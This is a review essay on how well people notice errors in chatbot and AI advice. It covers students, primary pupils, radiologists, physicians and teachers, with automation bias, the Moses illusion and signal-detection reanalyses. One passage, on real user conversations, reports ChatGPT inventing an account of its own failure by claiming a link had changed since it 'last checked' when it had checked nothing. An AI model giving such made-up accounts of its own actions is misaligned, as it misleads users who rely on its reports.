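Two recent studies of students give very different impressions of how well people catch a chatbot's errors. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and planted factual errors in some of its replies. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help, consult an online textbook or search the web. The researchers told them to report any problem with a button under each reply, and paid a small bonus for doing so.

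According to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), the university's account of the study, learners had on average only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. The errors also lowered learners' scores on practice problems. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the problems right, while a group whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66% of the same problems right.

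The learners least likely to report errors differed from those the errors harmed most. People with less experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors, while women and people who knew less about statistics had larger drops in their practice scores. One possible reason is that reports and practice scores measure different things. Someone who knows some statistics can overlook a bad reply, or not bother to report it, and still solve the problem from what she already knows, whereas a beginner has only the chatbot's reply to go on. That wouldn't explain the result for women. The setting was also only quasi-experimental, so these differences may partly reflect other ways in which the groups differed.

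Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors correctly more often, as the older theory predicts. Some learners thought the chatbot knew better than they did. Others checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which is a reasonable way for an expert to save effort but a poor one for a beginner. In a later paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), Li and colleagues say that earlier work attributed such missed errors to cognitive overload and a focus on short-term gains, as well as to overtrust. Cognitive overload fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account well, because a learner solving a problem has little attention left to check the chatbot.

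Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, got nearly the opposite result. They showed 38 engineering students four physics questions, each with an answer and a short rationale by the language model GPT-5.1. Two of the answers were wrong. Students judged whether each solution was correct and rated their confidence. They rejected the wrong solutions in 70 of 76 judgments (92%) and the right ones in 16 of 76 (21%). Pooled over students and questions, that gives a d′ of about 2.2 and a criterion of about −0.3, so these students were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones but slightly too ready to reject.

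Deutsch and Oca describe this pattern inconsistently. In the results section, they say students were less accurate on wrong solutions than on right ones, but the rates in the same sentence show the reverse. They conclude that engineering students "do not reliably detect" such errors, which seems inconsistent with a 92% detection rate. Their discussion section describes the pattern correctly. They also found that students who used AI more frequently tended to judge fewer solutions correctly (ρ = −0.364). But each student judged only four solutions, and the score combines false acceptances with false rejections, so the correlation doesn't show that frequent users were too trusting.

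Li and colleagues gave their learners more prompting than an ordinary user gets, including instructions to report errors, a button and a bonus, so prompting may not explain the whole gap between 15% and 92%. But the learners could carry on working without judging each reply, whereas Deutsch and Oca required a verdict on every solution. The two figures are therefore hard to compare, because a learner who did nothing counted as missing the error, while a student who answered at random would have rejected half the wrong solutions.

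The learners' reporting rate alone doesn't show that they were worse at spotting errors, because they may only have been more reluctant to report them. A group with a d′ of 2.2 would report 15% of errors if its threshold were so strict that it reported fewer than one sound reply in a thousand. But reluctance is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the learners' practice scores were about half those of the comparison group, and a learner who had spotted an error would presumably not have relied on it. Most of the unreported errors probably went unnoticed. The study can't show whether learners would have noticed them if asked, "Is this reply correct?"

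The samples and tasks differed as well. The engineering students had taken or were taking a course in the subject and had volunteered for a survey about judging AI solutions. Their questions came from multiple-choice tests of basic concepts, so a student could solve a problem herself and compare her answer with GPT-5.1's without reading the rationale. Li's learners differed in how much statistics they already knew, and those new to a topic may have had no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's.

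Other prompted studies suggest that these differences matter a great deal. Friedman and colleagues also required a verdict on each answer, but people rejected only an estimated 25% of the flawed short answers and 54% of the flawed medium-length ones. Catch rates among people who had to give a verdict therefore range from 25% to 92%, a spread of 67 points, compared with a gap of 77 points between Li's learners and Deutsch and Oca's students. Friedman's estimates are rough, but they show that requiring a verdict doesn't guarantee a high catch rate.

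So prompting probably explains part of the gap, but these studies don't show how much. To find out, researchers would have to give comparable people the same flawed replies and randomly assign some to judge each reply and others just to use it. The prompts in the cockpit study were a weaker version of asking people to judge each reply, and they had no effect. General instructions to be careful may well do little where a question about a particular answer would help, because people can follow a general instruction without stopping at the reply that contains the error.

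### How users catch errors in real conversations

Outside experiments, nobody plants errors or pays people to report them. In a master's thesis in linguistics, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) examined 24 conversations in which users challenged ChatGPT over an error. Erdal found them in WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, by searching for complaints from users and repeated apologies from the chatbot. These conversations show how people notice errors but not how often, because the search would have missed conversations in which nobody noticed one.

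Some users found the error by trying to use the answer. One wanted the driver page for an Acer laptop, received one wrong link after another, and gave up with "wrong again. I have to find it myself." Others already knew the answer was wrong and told the chatbot. A few tested the chatbot with questions they could already answer. This is an easy way to calibrate trust, but as Lee and See's idea of specificity makes clear, a chatbot's performance on a subject the user knows may be a poor guide to its performance on one she doesn't.

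Asking the chatbot what went wrong doesn't help either. After one failure, it suggested that the link might have changed since it "last checked", although it had never checked anything. Erdal argues that such explanations follow the user's accusation and are bound to mislead, because the model has no memory of why it produced the earlier reply. Users who adjust their trust in response are therefore relying on a made-up explanation.

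Users could immediately recognize the kind of errors that appeared in these conversations. An unsound argument for a plausible conclusion is much harder to notice. There is no broken link to alert the user, and if she already agrees with the conclusion, she has no obvious reason to reread the steps that led to it.

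## Does knowing the subject help?

Readers usually notice a false premise because it conflicts with something they remember. Someone who knows that nickel is magnetic has a reason to doubt the claim about magnets in the coin example, but other readers have no particular reason to look it up.

A reader therefore needs to know the relevant fact and recall it while she reads. Psychologists have known since the early 1980s that people often fail to use facts they know.

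### Missing errors about things one knows

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two. People make this mistake even when they know that it was Noah who took the animals in the Bible. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated it in 1981. They told participants that some questions might be unanswerable, but participants who knew the relevant facts still answered about 52% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong.

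Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, found that ignorance explains little of the illusion. They gave 200 Americans 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a wrong name or term, and always offered the option "This question can't be answered in this form." Afterwards they asked for each fact directly, such as which biblical figure took the animals. People fell for 54% of the faulty questions, and for 52% when the questions whose facts they didn't know were excluded. Laziness doesn't explain much either. In another experiment, students who could earn up to €12 for correct answers fell for an average of 8.1 of 20 faulty questions, compared with 9.6 for students who earned nothing extra.

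The usual explanation is that readers match a sentence only roughly against what they remember and move on if enough of it fits. According to *The Moses illusion*, the best-supported account is that readers inspect a sentence carefully only after they register a possible mismatch. Moses fits well enough to escape inspection because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures to whom God gave commands involving water. The illusion disappears if the question names Nixon instead. A shared surname can be enough to produce the illusion, as *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* showed with a question about what Louis Armstrong, the jazz musician, said when he first stepped onto the moon.

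The position of the error matters too. When Erickson and Mattson put the wrong name at the front of a statement and asked whether it was true or false, people missed 26.5% of the errors, about half as many as before. So people are probably more likely to miss a false premise when a sentence mentions it in passing than when the sentence asserts it.

People who miss the error may still sense that something is wrong. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) had people answer questions containing such errors quickly while doing another task, then let them reconsider. Some people avoided the illusion even in their hurried answers. Those who fell for it were less confident than they were on normal questions, which suggests that the error made them somewhat suspicious, but not enough to object.

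Speckmann and Unkelbach's numbers fit this. Their American participants called about 32% of the faulty questions unanswerable, but only 2% of the normal ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a criterion of about 1.2, so they could tell the two kinds apart fairly well but needed a lot of evidence before objecting. The numbers would be the same if the right fact came to mind for a third of the faulty questions and not at all for the rest, but that would make it hard to explain why people who missed an error felt less sure. *Memory and the Moses illusion* also found that people catch more of these errors when errors are more common, just as people searching cluttered pictures for tools find more of them when more pictures contain one.

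Knowing a subject very well reduces the Moses illusion, in which people miss a false detail in a question, but doesn't remove it. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both fields. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were in fact searching for gold. Students fell for fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat those errors later. But they still fell for some, even when the researchers bolded and underlined them, so they can't simply have skipped over the words. According to an article on Brewminate, biology graduate students tried to answer a question that began by saying that water contains two atoms of helium.

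Repetition can also make people neglect what they know. People find a statement easier to process the second time they meet it, and they tend to take that ease as a sign of truth. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that repeating a false statement, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth, made it seem truer even to participants who later showed that they knew better. Researchers had assumed that repetition has this effect only when people can't judge a claim for themselves. From a statistical model of the answers, Fazio and colleagues concluded that people sometimes rely on ease of reading even when they could have used their knowledge.

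Repetition can make a false statement, such as "the Atlantic is the largest ocean", seem truer than before even if it still seems false. In *Competing cues*, Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017) found that older adults relied on their knowledge instead of on how easily a statement read. In *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) found that people who concentrate on accuracy from the start don't show the effect. Knowledge seems to protect people mainly when something prompts them to use it.

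### Physics students and early ChatGPT

Two studies from 2023 tested students on physics answers from early versions of ChatGPT. Their findings about the chatbot are out of date, but they still provide some evidence about its readers.

Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, surveyed 102 first- and second-year students and analysed responses from 97. The students rated four answers to each of three mechanics questions. All the answers were labelled as ChatGPT's, but the researchers had written one of the four, a correct sample solution. ChatGPT had written the other three, each of which was wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading. Before reading the answers, students estimated how many points out of six they would have earned on the question in an exam.

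The first question was about a solid and a hollow cylinder rolling down a slope, and most students had seen it as an exercise a few weeks earlier. Students rated the scientific accuracy of the sample solution at 4.0 out of 5 and the ChatGPT answers at about 2.1 on average. The gap was wider among students who expected to do well. The result was similar but slightly weaker for a question about waves, which required students to apply recent material.

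The third question was why scraps of paper in a glass of stirred water collect in the middle of the bottom. The problem was new to most students, and the gap here was unrelated to the marks they expected. One ChatGPT answer, which attributed the effect to buoyancy, was rated nearly as highly as the sample solution. According to the abstract, students rated the two equally, but in the paper's own test the sample solution scored significantly higher on accuracy (p = 0.01).

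Students also tended to rate an answer as more accurate if they thought it was well written, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.60. Good writing may have made incorrect physics seem right, or students who knew an explanation was wrong may have rated its writing lower as a result.

In *Unreflected Acceptance* (Krupp, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), 39 students, mostly from physics and engineering, worked on problems instead of judging ready-made answers. They had 30 minutes for four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school pupils. The 27 who could use ChatGPT scored 1.0 out of 12 points on average, and the 12 who had a search engine scored 1.8. The ChatGPT group could rate each reply as good, neutral or bad, and rated 47% as good, while physicists judged only about 22% to be correct.

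Krupp and colleagues report that students approved 57% of the wrong replies, but this figure seems to leave out replies that students rated neutral. If those are included, the share approved falls to somewhat over a third, which is still a lot for people judging answers in a field they had studied.

The study also included a 17-question physics test, which students took without help. In the ChatGPT group, students with higher test scores did better on the problems (τ = 0.37), but students who rated their own knowledge highly did not. This is a reason to be wary of studies that rely on people's ratings of their own knowledge, as Dahlkemper and colleagues did. The result is weaker evidence that knowledge helps people catch errors, because a student who knows more physics would probably solve more problems even if she believed everything ChatGPT told her.

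Deutsch and Oca's engineering students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions they saw. They could presumably answer many of their more basic questions themselves, whereas Krupp's students evidently couldn't answer theirs. Being able to answer the question seems to matter more than a background in physics.

### Primary pupils and a robot tutor

A 2023 study of children supports this more directly, because it recorded whether each child knew the answer to each question. In *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues took a humanoid robot into an English primary school and had it read out ChatGPT's answers to maths questions. For each of 20 questions, the 77 pupils, aged roughly 7 to 11, wrote down their own answer, heard the robot's, and then marked one of five faces to show how correct they thought the robot was.

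About half the robot's answers were correct, and the rest were wrong or partly correct. The partly correct ones were apparently four right answers with wrong explanations and one incomplete answer. The table pools all pupils and questions, and it counts a reply as rejected if the pupil marked either of the two faces for "wrong".

| | Pupil's own answer was right | Pupil's own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
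| Rejected the robot's wrong answers | 176 of 217 (81%) | 156 of 243 (64%) |
| Rejected its right answers | 22 of 533 (4%) | 108 of 248 (44%) |
| Rejected its partly correct answers | 32 of 177 (18%) | 71 of 120 (59%) |
| Sensitivity (d′), wrong against right answers | 2.6 | 0.5 |

Pupils who had solved a question themselves were excellent at judging the robot's reply to it, while those who hadn't were poor at it. Some of this difference probably comes from the questions, since a question that is easy to solve may also make a wrong reply look odder. Year 5 pupils were not significantly better than Year 3 pupils at spotting the robot's errors, even though they had studied maths for two more years and all the questions came from the Year 3 curriculum.

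In the same counts, however, pupils were right on 68% of the questions that ChatGPT answered correctly but on only 47% of those it got wrong. Questions that were hard for ChatGPT were also hard for the pupils, so they knew least where they most needed to know the subject. If this holds for adults and newer systems, readers will be worse at catching a chatbot's mistakes in a subject than their overall knowledge of it suggests.

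### The novice's trap

Some of Li and colleagues' learners checked only the replies that conflicted with their own beliefs. This approach can fail a beginner. If she has no belief about the matter, she won't notice a conflict. If she has a wrong belief, she will often object to correct answers, and she will accept any wrong answer based on the same misconception.

The children who had answered the question wrong rejected 44% of the robot's right answers, about ten times the rate of the children who had solved it. They also rejected 64% of its wrong answers, but some of those rejections were probably luck. A child who thinks that 7 × 8 is 54 will reject 58 as readily as she rejects 56. In a study that showed her only wrong answers, her rejection of 58 would count as catching an error.

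However, these children rejected fewer than half of the robot's right answers, so they weren't only checking whether its answers matched their own wrong ones. Some may have realized their mistake when they heard the correct answer, since it's often easier to recognize a solution than to find one. Others may have deferred to the robot or taken a cue from their classmates, as up to 20 children sat in the room together.

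### Can a little knowledge be worse than none?

People who think they know a subject may not be better at judging explanations of it. In *The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025), 63 French pupils aged 14 to 15 worked on six science problems with ChatGPT and rated each reply on a three-point scale. The researchers classed replies as high-level if they were clear and helped pupils understand, for instance by explaining a mechanism, and as low-level if they were vague, circular or fragmentary. Pupils approved 71% of the low-level replies and 76% of the high-level ones. Their average d′, a measure of how well they told the two kinds apart, was 0.07, no better than chance. Pupils who were more confident that they already knew the topic did worse (β = −0.35, p = 0.04), which the researchers attribute to reduced vigilance.

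There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The flaw was vagueness, not falsehood, and a pupil who knows the topic can fill in what a vague reply leaves out, so she may be right to find it useful. The middle point of the scale stood for "general/incomplete" information, which fairly describes a vague reply, but the 71% figure counts that rating as approval. Pupils also rated their own knowledge, so the result may reflect overconfidence more than partial knowledge. Dahlkemper and colleagues relied on self-ratings too, but found the opposite on their two easier questions, where students who expected higher marks judged more like experts.

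Partial knowledge of a subject could leave a reader worse off than no knowledge. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A reader has an opinion on 40 of them, and 28 of her opinions are correct. If she follows her own opinion on those 40 and the chatbot on the other 60, of which it gets 54 right, she ends up with 82 correct answers. A novice who accepted all the chatbot's answers would have 90. A reader who always follows her own opinions does worse than the novice whenever those opinions are less reliable than the chatbot's answers to the same questions, and this will happen to more readers as chatbots improve.

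But she could look up the answer whenever she and the chatbot disagree. If their mistakes are independent, she would make about 14 searches and find about three of the chatbot's ten errors. She would end up with about 93 correct answers, provided the searches are accurate. The same knowledge does harm only when she treats a disagreement as proof that the chatbot is wrong.

Someone with partial knowledge may also know the answer but not the reason for it. One of the ChatGPT replies in Dahlkemper's study correctly stated that the solid cylinder reaches the bottom of the slope first. But it wrongly explained that the solid cylinder has the higher moment of inertia, meaning that it is harder to spin, when it has the lower one. A student who remembered only which cylinder wins would see no error. Dahlkemper and colleagues tried out answers on staff and older students before the main survey, and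 this reply got the best ratings of ChatGPT's replies to that question.

The robot's partly correct replies, most of which paired a right answer with a wrong explanation, show the same problem. Pupils who had the right answer rejected only 18% of these replies, while pupils who had it wrong rejected 59%. This is the one comparison in these studies where people who knew more objected to fewer flawed replies. The pupils with wrong answers probably rejected the replies because the robot's answer differed from theirs, not because they noticed the flaw in the explanation. The pupils who accepted the replies weren't necessarily careless, because the researchers had asked them whether the robot's answer was correct, and it usually was.

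## Do experienced professionals catch what beginners miss?

Experienced airline pilots missed about half of the automation's failures in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Professionals might be expected to do better, because they usually have an answer of their own and years of practice should improve it. Primary pupils, for example, were good at judging a robot's answer to a maths question they had solved themselves.

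To find out whether experience helps, researchers have to give the same wrong advice to people with more and less experience. Most of these experiments come from radiology, where researchers can easily mix a few wrong suggestions in with right ones.

### Radiologists and an invented AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A system that is right 70% of the time, as this one was over those 40 images, would get its first ten right only about 3% of the time.

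| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the groups hardly differed. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced, but still only about 45.5% of the time. That figure is rough because there were only five very experienced radiologists. They had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study.

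Wrong advice explains only part of the 60-point gap for the inexperienced radiologists. The figures on the left of the table are for radiologists who had just seen the right answer, not for radiologists working alone, so the gap also includes how much the right suggestions helped.

A simple model gives a rough idea of what is going on. Suppose a radiologist adopts the suggestion in a share w of cases, whether it is right or wrong. In the other cases she uses her own judgement, which is right a share a of the time. If R is her accuracy with right suggestions and W her accuracy with wrong ones, then R = w + (1 − w)a and W = (1 − w)a, which gives

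w = R − W

a = W / (1 − w)

On these assumptions, the inexperienced radiologists adopted the suggestion in 60% of cases and would have been right 49% of the time on their own. The very experienced ones adopted it in 37% of cases and would have been right 72% of the time. So their advantage came both from relying on the system less and from being better at grading mammograms.

The inexperienced and very experienced radiologists needed different remedies. Over the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group's average accuracy works out at about 62%, compared with 70% for the supposed AI, so they would have done better by copying it every time. The very experienced group reached about 71%, roughly the same as the supposed AI.

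The radiologists were judging a category with no supporting argument, so they had no false premise or invalid step to find. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether people will stick to their own reading of an image when a machine disagrees.

### False alarms and missed cancers

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) on the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, a comparison that Dratsch's experiment lacks. On some scans the AI had marked something harmless, such as a normal widening where a small vessel branches off.

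Without AI, all three experience groups called these scans unremarkable about equally often, between 60% and 63% of the time. When the AI raised its false alarms, the figure dropped to 23% among inexperienced readers and 47% among moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Since the groups had done about equally well on this measure without AI, the very experienced readers differed in that the false alarms didn't sway them. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, and readers who ignored the AI completely would also have stayed at 63%.

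An AI system can also mislead by failing to flag something. A radiologist's ability to recognize a tumour is not much use if the AI has led her to look elsewhere. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade press, the median reader's detection rate for cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency predicts.

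### Physicians with language models

A language model can list the evidence for and against a diagnosis, which usually gives a physician more to check than a category or a mark on a scan would. This might help an experienced physician find a mistake, or it might make the mistake more convincing.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 registered physicians who took part had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them and use conventional resources. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

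Three other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group with errors, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Those averages understate the effect of an error, because half the recommendations in the second group were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group got about 62% of the other three right. The errors would then have prevented a correct diagnosis in about three cases out of ten. The physicians still diagnosed most of the cases with bad advice correctly. They did much better than Dratsch's radiologists, although the tasks have little in common.

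All 44 physicians had taken the course, so we can't tell from the trial whether the course helped. Perhaps untrained physicians would have done much worse. But the trial does show that medical training and 20 hours on the weaknesses of language models are not enough to protect people from such errors, even when looking at the advice is optional.

Physicians seem to do worse when the machine has already completed the task. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them. According to PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average physician missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only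 one of the 20 fixed all four. The medical reference service epocrates reports that, for each error, 13 to 15 physicians failed to address it adequately.

This was closer to unprompted checking than the trial in Pakistan was. A physician diagnosing a case must form her own opinion, which may clash with a wrong recommendation, whereas one given a complete, polite draft only has to decide whether to send it. Of the 20 physicians, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 80% that they reduced their mental workload. Some may have noticed a problem and judged it too minor to correct, but that seems unlikely to explain so many failures, since the errors included harmful omissions.

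None of this shows how beginners would have done, but *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors at different stages of training. Its participants were 20 radiology residents, who are qualified doctors training as specialists. Ten were in their first three years. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a dedicated rotation in breast imaging.

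The residents read written reports of 15 fictional breast cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo had generated the reports, and two radiologists had checked them and decided the right answers. Each report came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer and a short interpretation of that estimate. Every case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one version of each case. The residents then assigned a BI-RADS score and decided what to do next, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

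Early-stage residents chose the right next step 77.3% of the time when the estimates were correct and 45.3% when the estimates were wrong. Advanced residents scored 90.7% and 89.3%, so the wrong estimates hardly affected them. The largest drop was in cancer cases, where early-stage residents went from 92% to 48%.

Early-stage residents had problems besides trusting the AI too much. Even when its estimate was right, they gave only 44% of the cancers a score in the correct range. When residents classified a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still followed that estimate in choosing the next step 19.4% of the time.

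The two groups differed sharply, but the study was small and used written descriptions, so the residents never had to interpret an image. They also filled in an online form unsupervised and could have looked things up. The advanced residents had both more years of training and the breast-imaging rotation, so it's impossible to tell which protected them.

### Years of practice and measured skill

Experience looks much less important in larger studies. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers measured error as the distance between that estimate and the best available answer, and the AI's benefit as the reduction in that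 error.

The benefit varied a lot between radiologists. With AI, some radiologists' average error fell by as much as 1.4 points and others' rose by as much as 1.3. Errors without AI averaged between 6 and 14 points. Years of experience didn't predict who would benefit, and neither did a specialization in chest radiology or previous use of AI tools.

Years of experience are only a proxy for skill, so Yu and colleagues also measured skill directly, using each radiologist's error without AI. This didn't reliably predict how much radiologists benefited from AI either, but it did predict how well they performed with it. The group with the smallest errors on their own had an average error of about 8 points with AI, compared with about 15 for the group with the largest.

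To get this result, Yu and colleagues had to measure radiologists' skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another, because luck can distort both measures when the cases are the same. A radiologist who has bad luck on a case when she reads it alone will probably do better on it with AI, and it will look as if the AI helped a weak reader. One who made a lucky guess the first time will seem to have been harmed. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases for both measures, they found a strong but spurious link between skill and benefit, which disappeared when they used separate sets.

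The same problem may affect a study of beginners. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses for a case, then consult a chatbot and rank them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and students who had done badly at first improved most. Some of that improvement is probably real, since a student who has no idea can learn a lot from a chatbot. But students who had ranked the diagnoses badly by chance would tend to improve on a second attempt even without the chatbot, and those who started with a perfect ranking could only stay the same or get worse.

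Students whose answers got worse and students whose answers got better both rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change. They could tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but apparently couldn't tell whether the change had improved their answers.

Yu's result is weaker evidence against experience than it first appears, because the AI was seldom badly wrong. Its prediction was within 20 points of the truth in about 176,000 of the judgments Yu and colleagues analysed, and off by more than 80 points in only 371. In those 371, the radiologists' error was 17 points larger with AI than without it. Even a radiologist who was very good at catching these large errors would hardly have improved her overall average. The study is good evidence about who benefits from AI overall, but a difference in how well people catch the AI's worst mistakes could easily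 have gone undetected.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested the response to bad advice more directly. They sent eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

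The radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other physicians were about 38 points less accurate. Of the radiologists, 28% rejected both pieces of wrong advice and another 28% got both cases wrong. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% got both wrong. These shares imply that with wrong advice, the radiologists diagnosed correctly about 50% of the time and the other physicians about 38%.

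Gaube and colleagues call a physician "susceptible" if they got both of the cases with wrong advice wrong. Some of these physicians would have got a difficult X-ray wrong without any advice, so the term doesn't only identify those whom the advice misled. Radiologists with more years of experience tended to make more accurate diagnoses overall. But none of the characteristics the study measured, including experience, predicted who would be susceptible, and some physicians who were highly accurate overall were susceptible.

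Bad advice was especially harmful on certain X-rays, including two where the abnormality was in a place readers often overlook, behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Experience should teach physicians where their colleagues tend to make mistakes, but a physician can work for years without learning this if nobody tells her what she missed.

The largest such study, by Goulas and colleagues, is outside medicine. Greek teachers with an average of 20 years' experience corrected wrong marks. Their task was easy because they had a list showing which of the student's five answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark by counting.

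Even so, when the original mark was three points off, the teachers' own marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points away from the fair one on average, so they corrected only about half of the error or less. Teachers may weigh a student's answers differently from the researchers, which could explain some of the remaining gap, but the gap also suggests that the original mark biased theirs towards it, whoever had supposedly given it.

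When a mark was too harsh, the AI label added only about 0.3 points to teachers' error on a ten-point scale. When the mark was too generous, teachers corrected "AI" and "human" marks about equally well. The label's effect didn't differ significantly with years of teaching. It was clearer among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology, but the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for their counterparts, so the pattern may not be real.

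Goulas and colleagues explain teachers' extra deference to harsh marks by suggesting that strictness made the AI seem more able. This conflicts with their report that teachers considered the AI less able than a human colleague whether the mark was harsh or generous. The teachers also rated the grader after giving their own marks, so some may have adjusted their opinion to justify what they had done.

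The small and large studies conflict partly because they count different things as experience. The breast-imaging residents who resisted wrong estimates had recently trained in the task they were tested on. Yu and colleagues divided radiologists at six years of practice, so a doctor with seven years was in the same group as one with thirty. Goulas's teachers hardly needed their experience because they could rely mostly on the list. Learning a task properly probably makes people much better at resisting bad advice about it, and further years of doing the job probably add less. The very experienced readers in the mammogram and aneurysm studies are evidence that extra years can matter, but there were only a handful of them.

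Published research may also exaggerate the contrast, because small studies are more likely to be noticed if they find large effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large the harm is.

### Better judgement or less deference?

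Experts may resist bad advice because they take less advice overall, not because they are better at recognizing when it is bad. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that experienced professional forecasters relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and that this made them less accurate. If the same is true in medicine, senior doctors will reject more of a machine's mistakes but also more of its correct answers.

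The model of the mammogram readers can be applied to the other two experiments that varied whether the advice was right. The "Reliance" column gives w, the share of cases in which people would have adopted the advice whatever it was. The last column gives a, their accuracy when they used their own judgement.

| Group | Right advice | Wrong advice | Reliance | Own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
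| Dratsch: inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% | 60% | 49% |
| Dratsch: very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% | 37% | 72% |
| Gaube: non-radiologists | 75% | 38% | 38% | 61% |
| Gaube: radiologists | 90% | 50% | 40% | 84% |
| Dusunceli Atman: early-stage residents | 77% | 45% | 32% | 67% |
| Dusunceli Atman: advanced residents | 91% | 89% | 1% | 91% |

In all three experiments, the more expert group had better judgement of its own, and in two of them it also relied less on the advice. Gaube's radiologists did not rely on it less. They did better with wrong advice only because they were better at reading X-rays. So a much stronger diagnostician can follow bad advice as readily as a weaker one.

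No expert group did worse than the beginners when the advice was right, although experts who rejected advice indiscriminately might have. This doesn't rule out indiscriminate rejection, because a skilled reader who ignores the machine will still be right most of the time. The model also can't show whether experts can tell good advice from bad, because it assumes that people can't.

People's ratings of the advice are more informative. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked the residents to rate their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents gave right estimates a median of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, while early-stage residents gave them 4 and 3. This pattern fits higher sensitivity among the advanced residents rather than a general suspicion of AI, which would have lowered their ratings of both right and wrong estimates.

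The pattern was similar among the physicians in Gaube's study. Radiologists and other physicians both rated wrong advice lower than right advice, but the difference was two and a half times as large among the radiologists. The radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice labeled as coming from AI, even though its content was the same, while the label made no significant difference to the other physicians' ratings. The radiologists were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong, but also somewhat prejudiced against machine advice in general.

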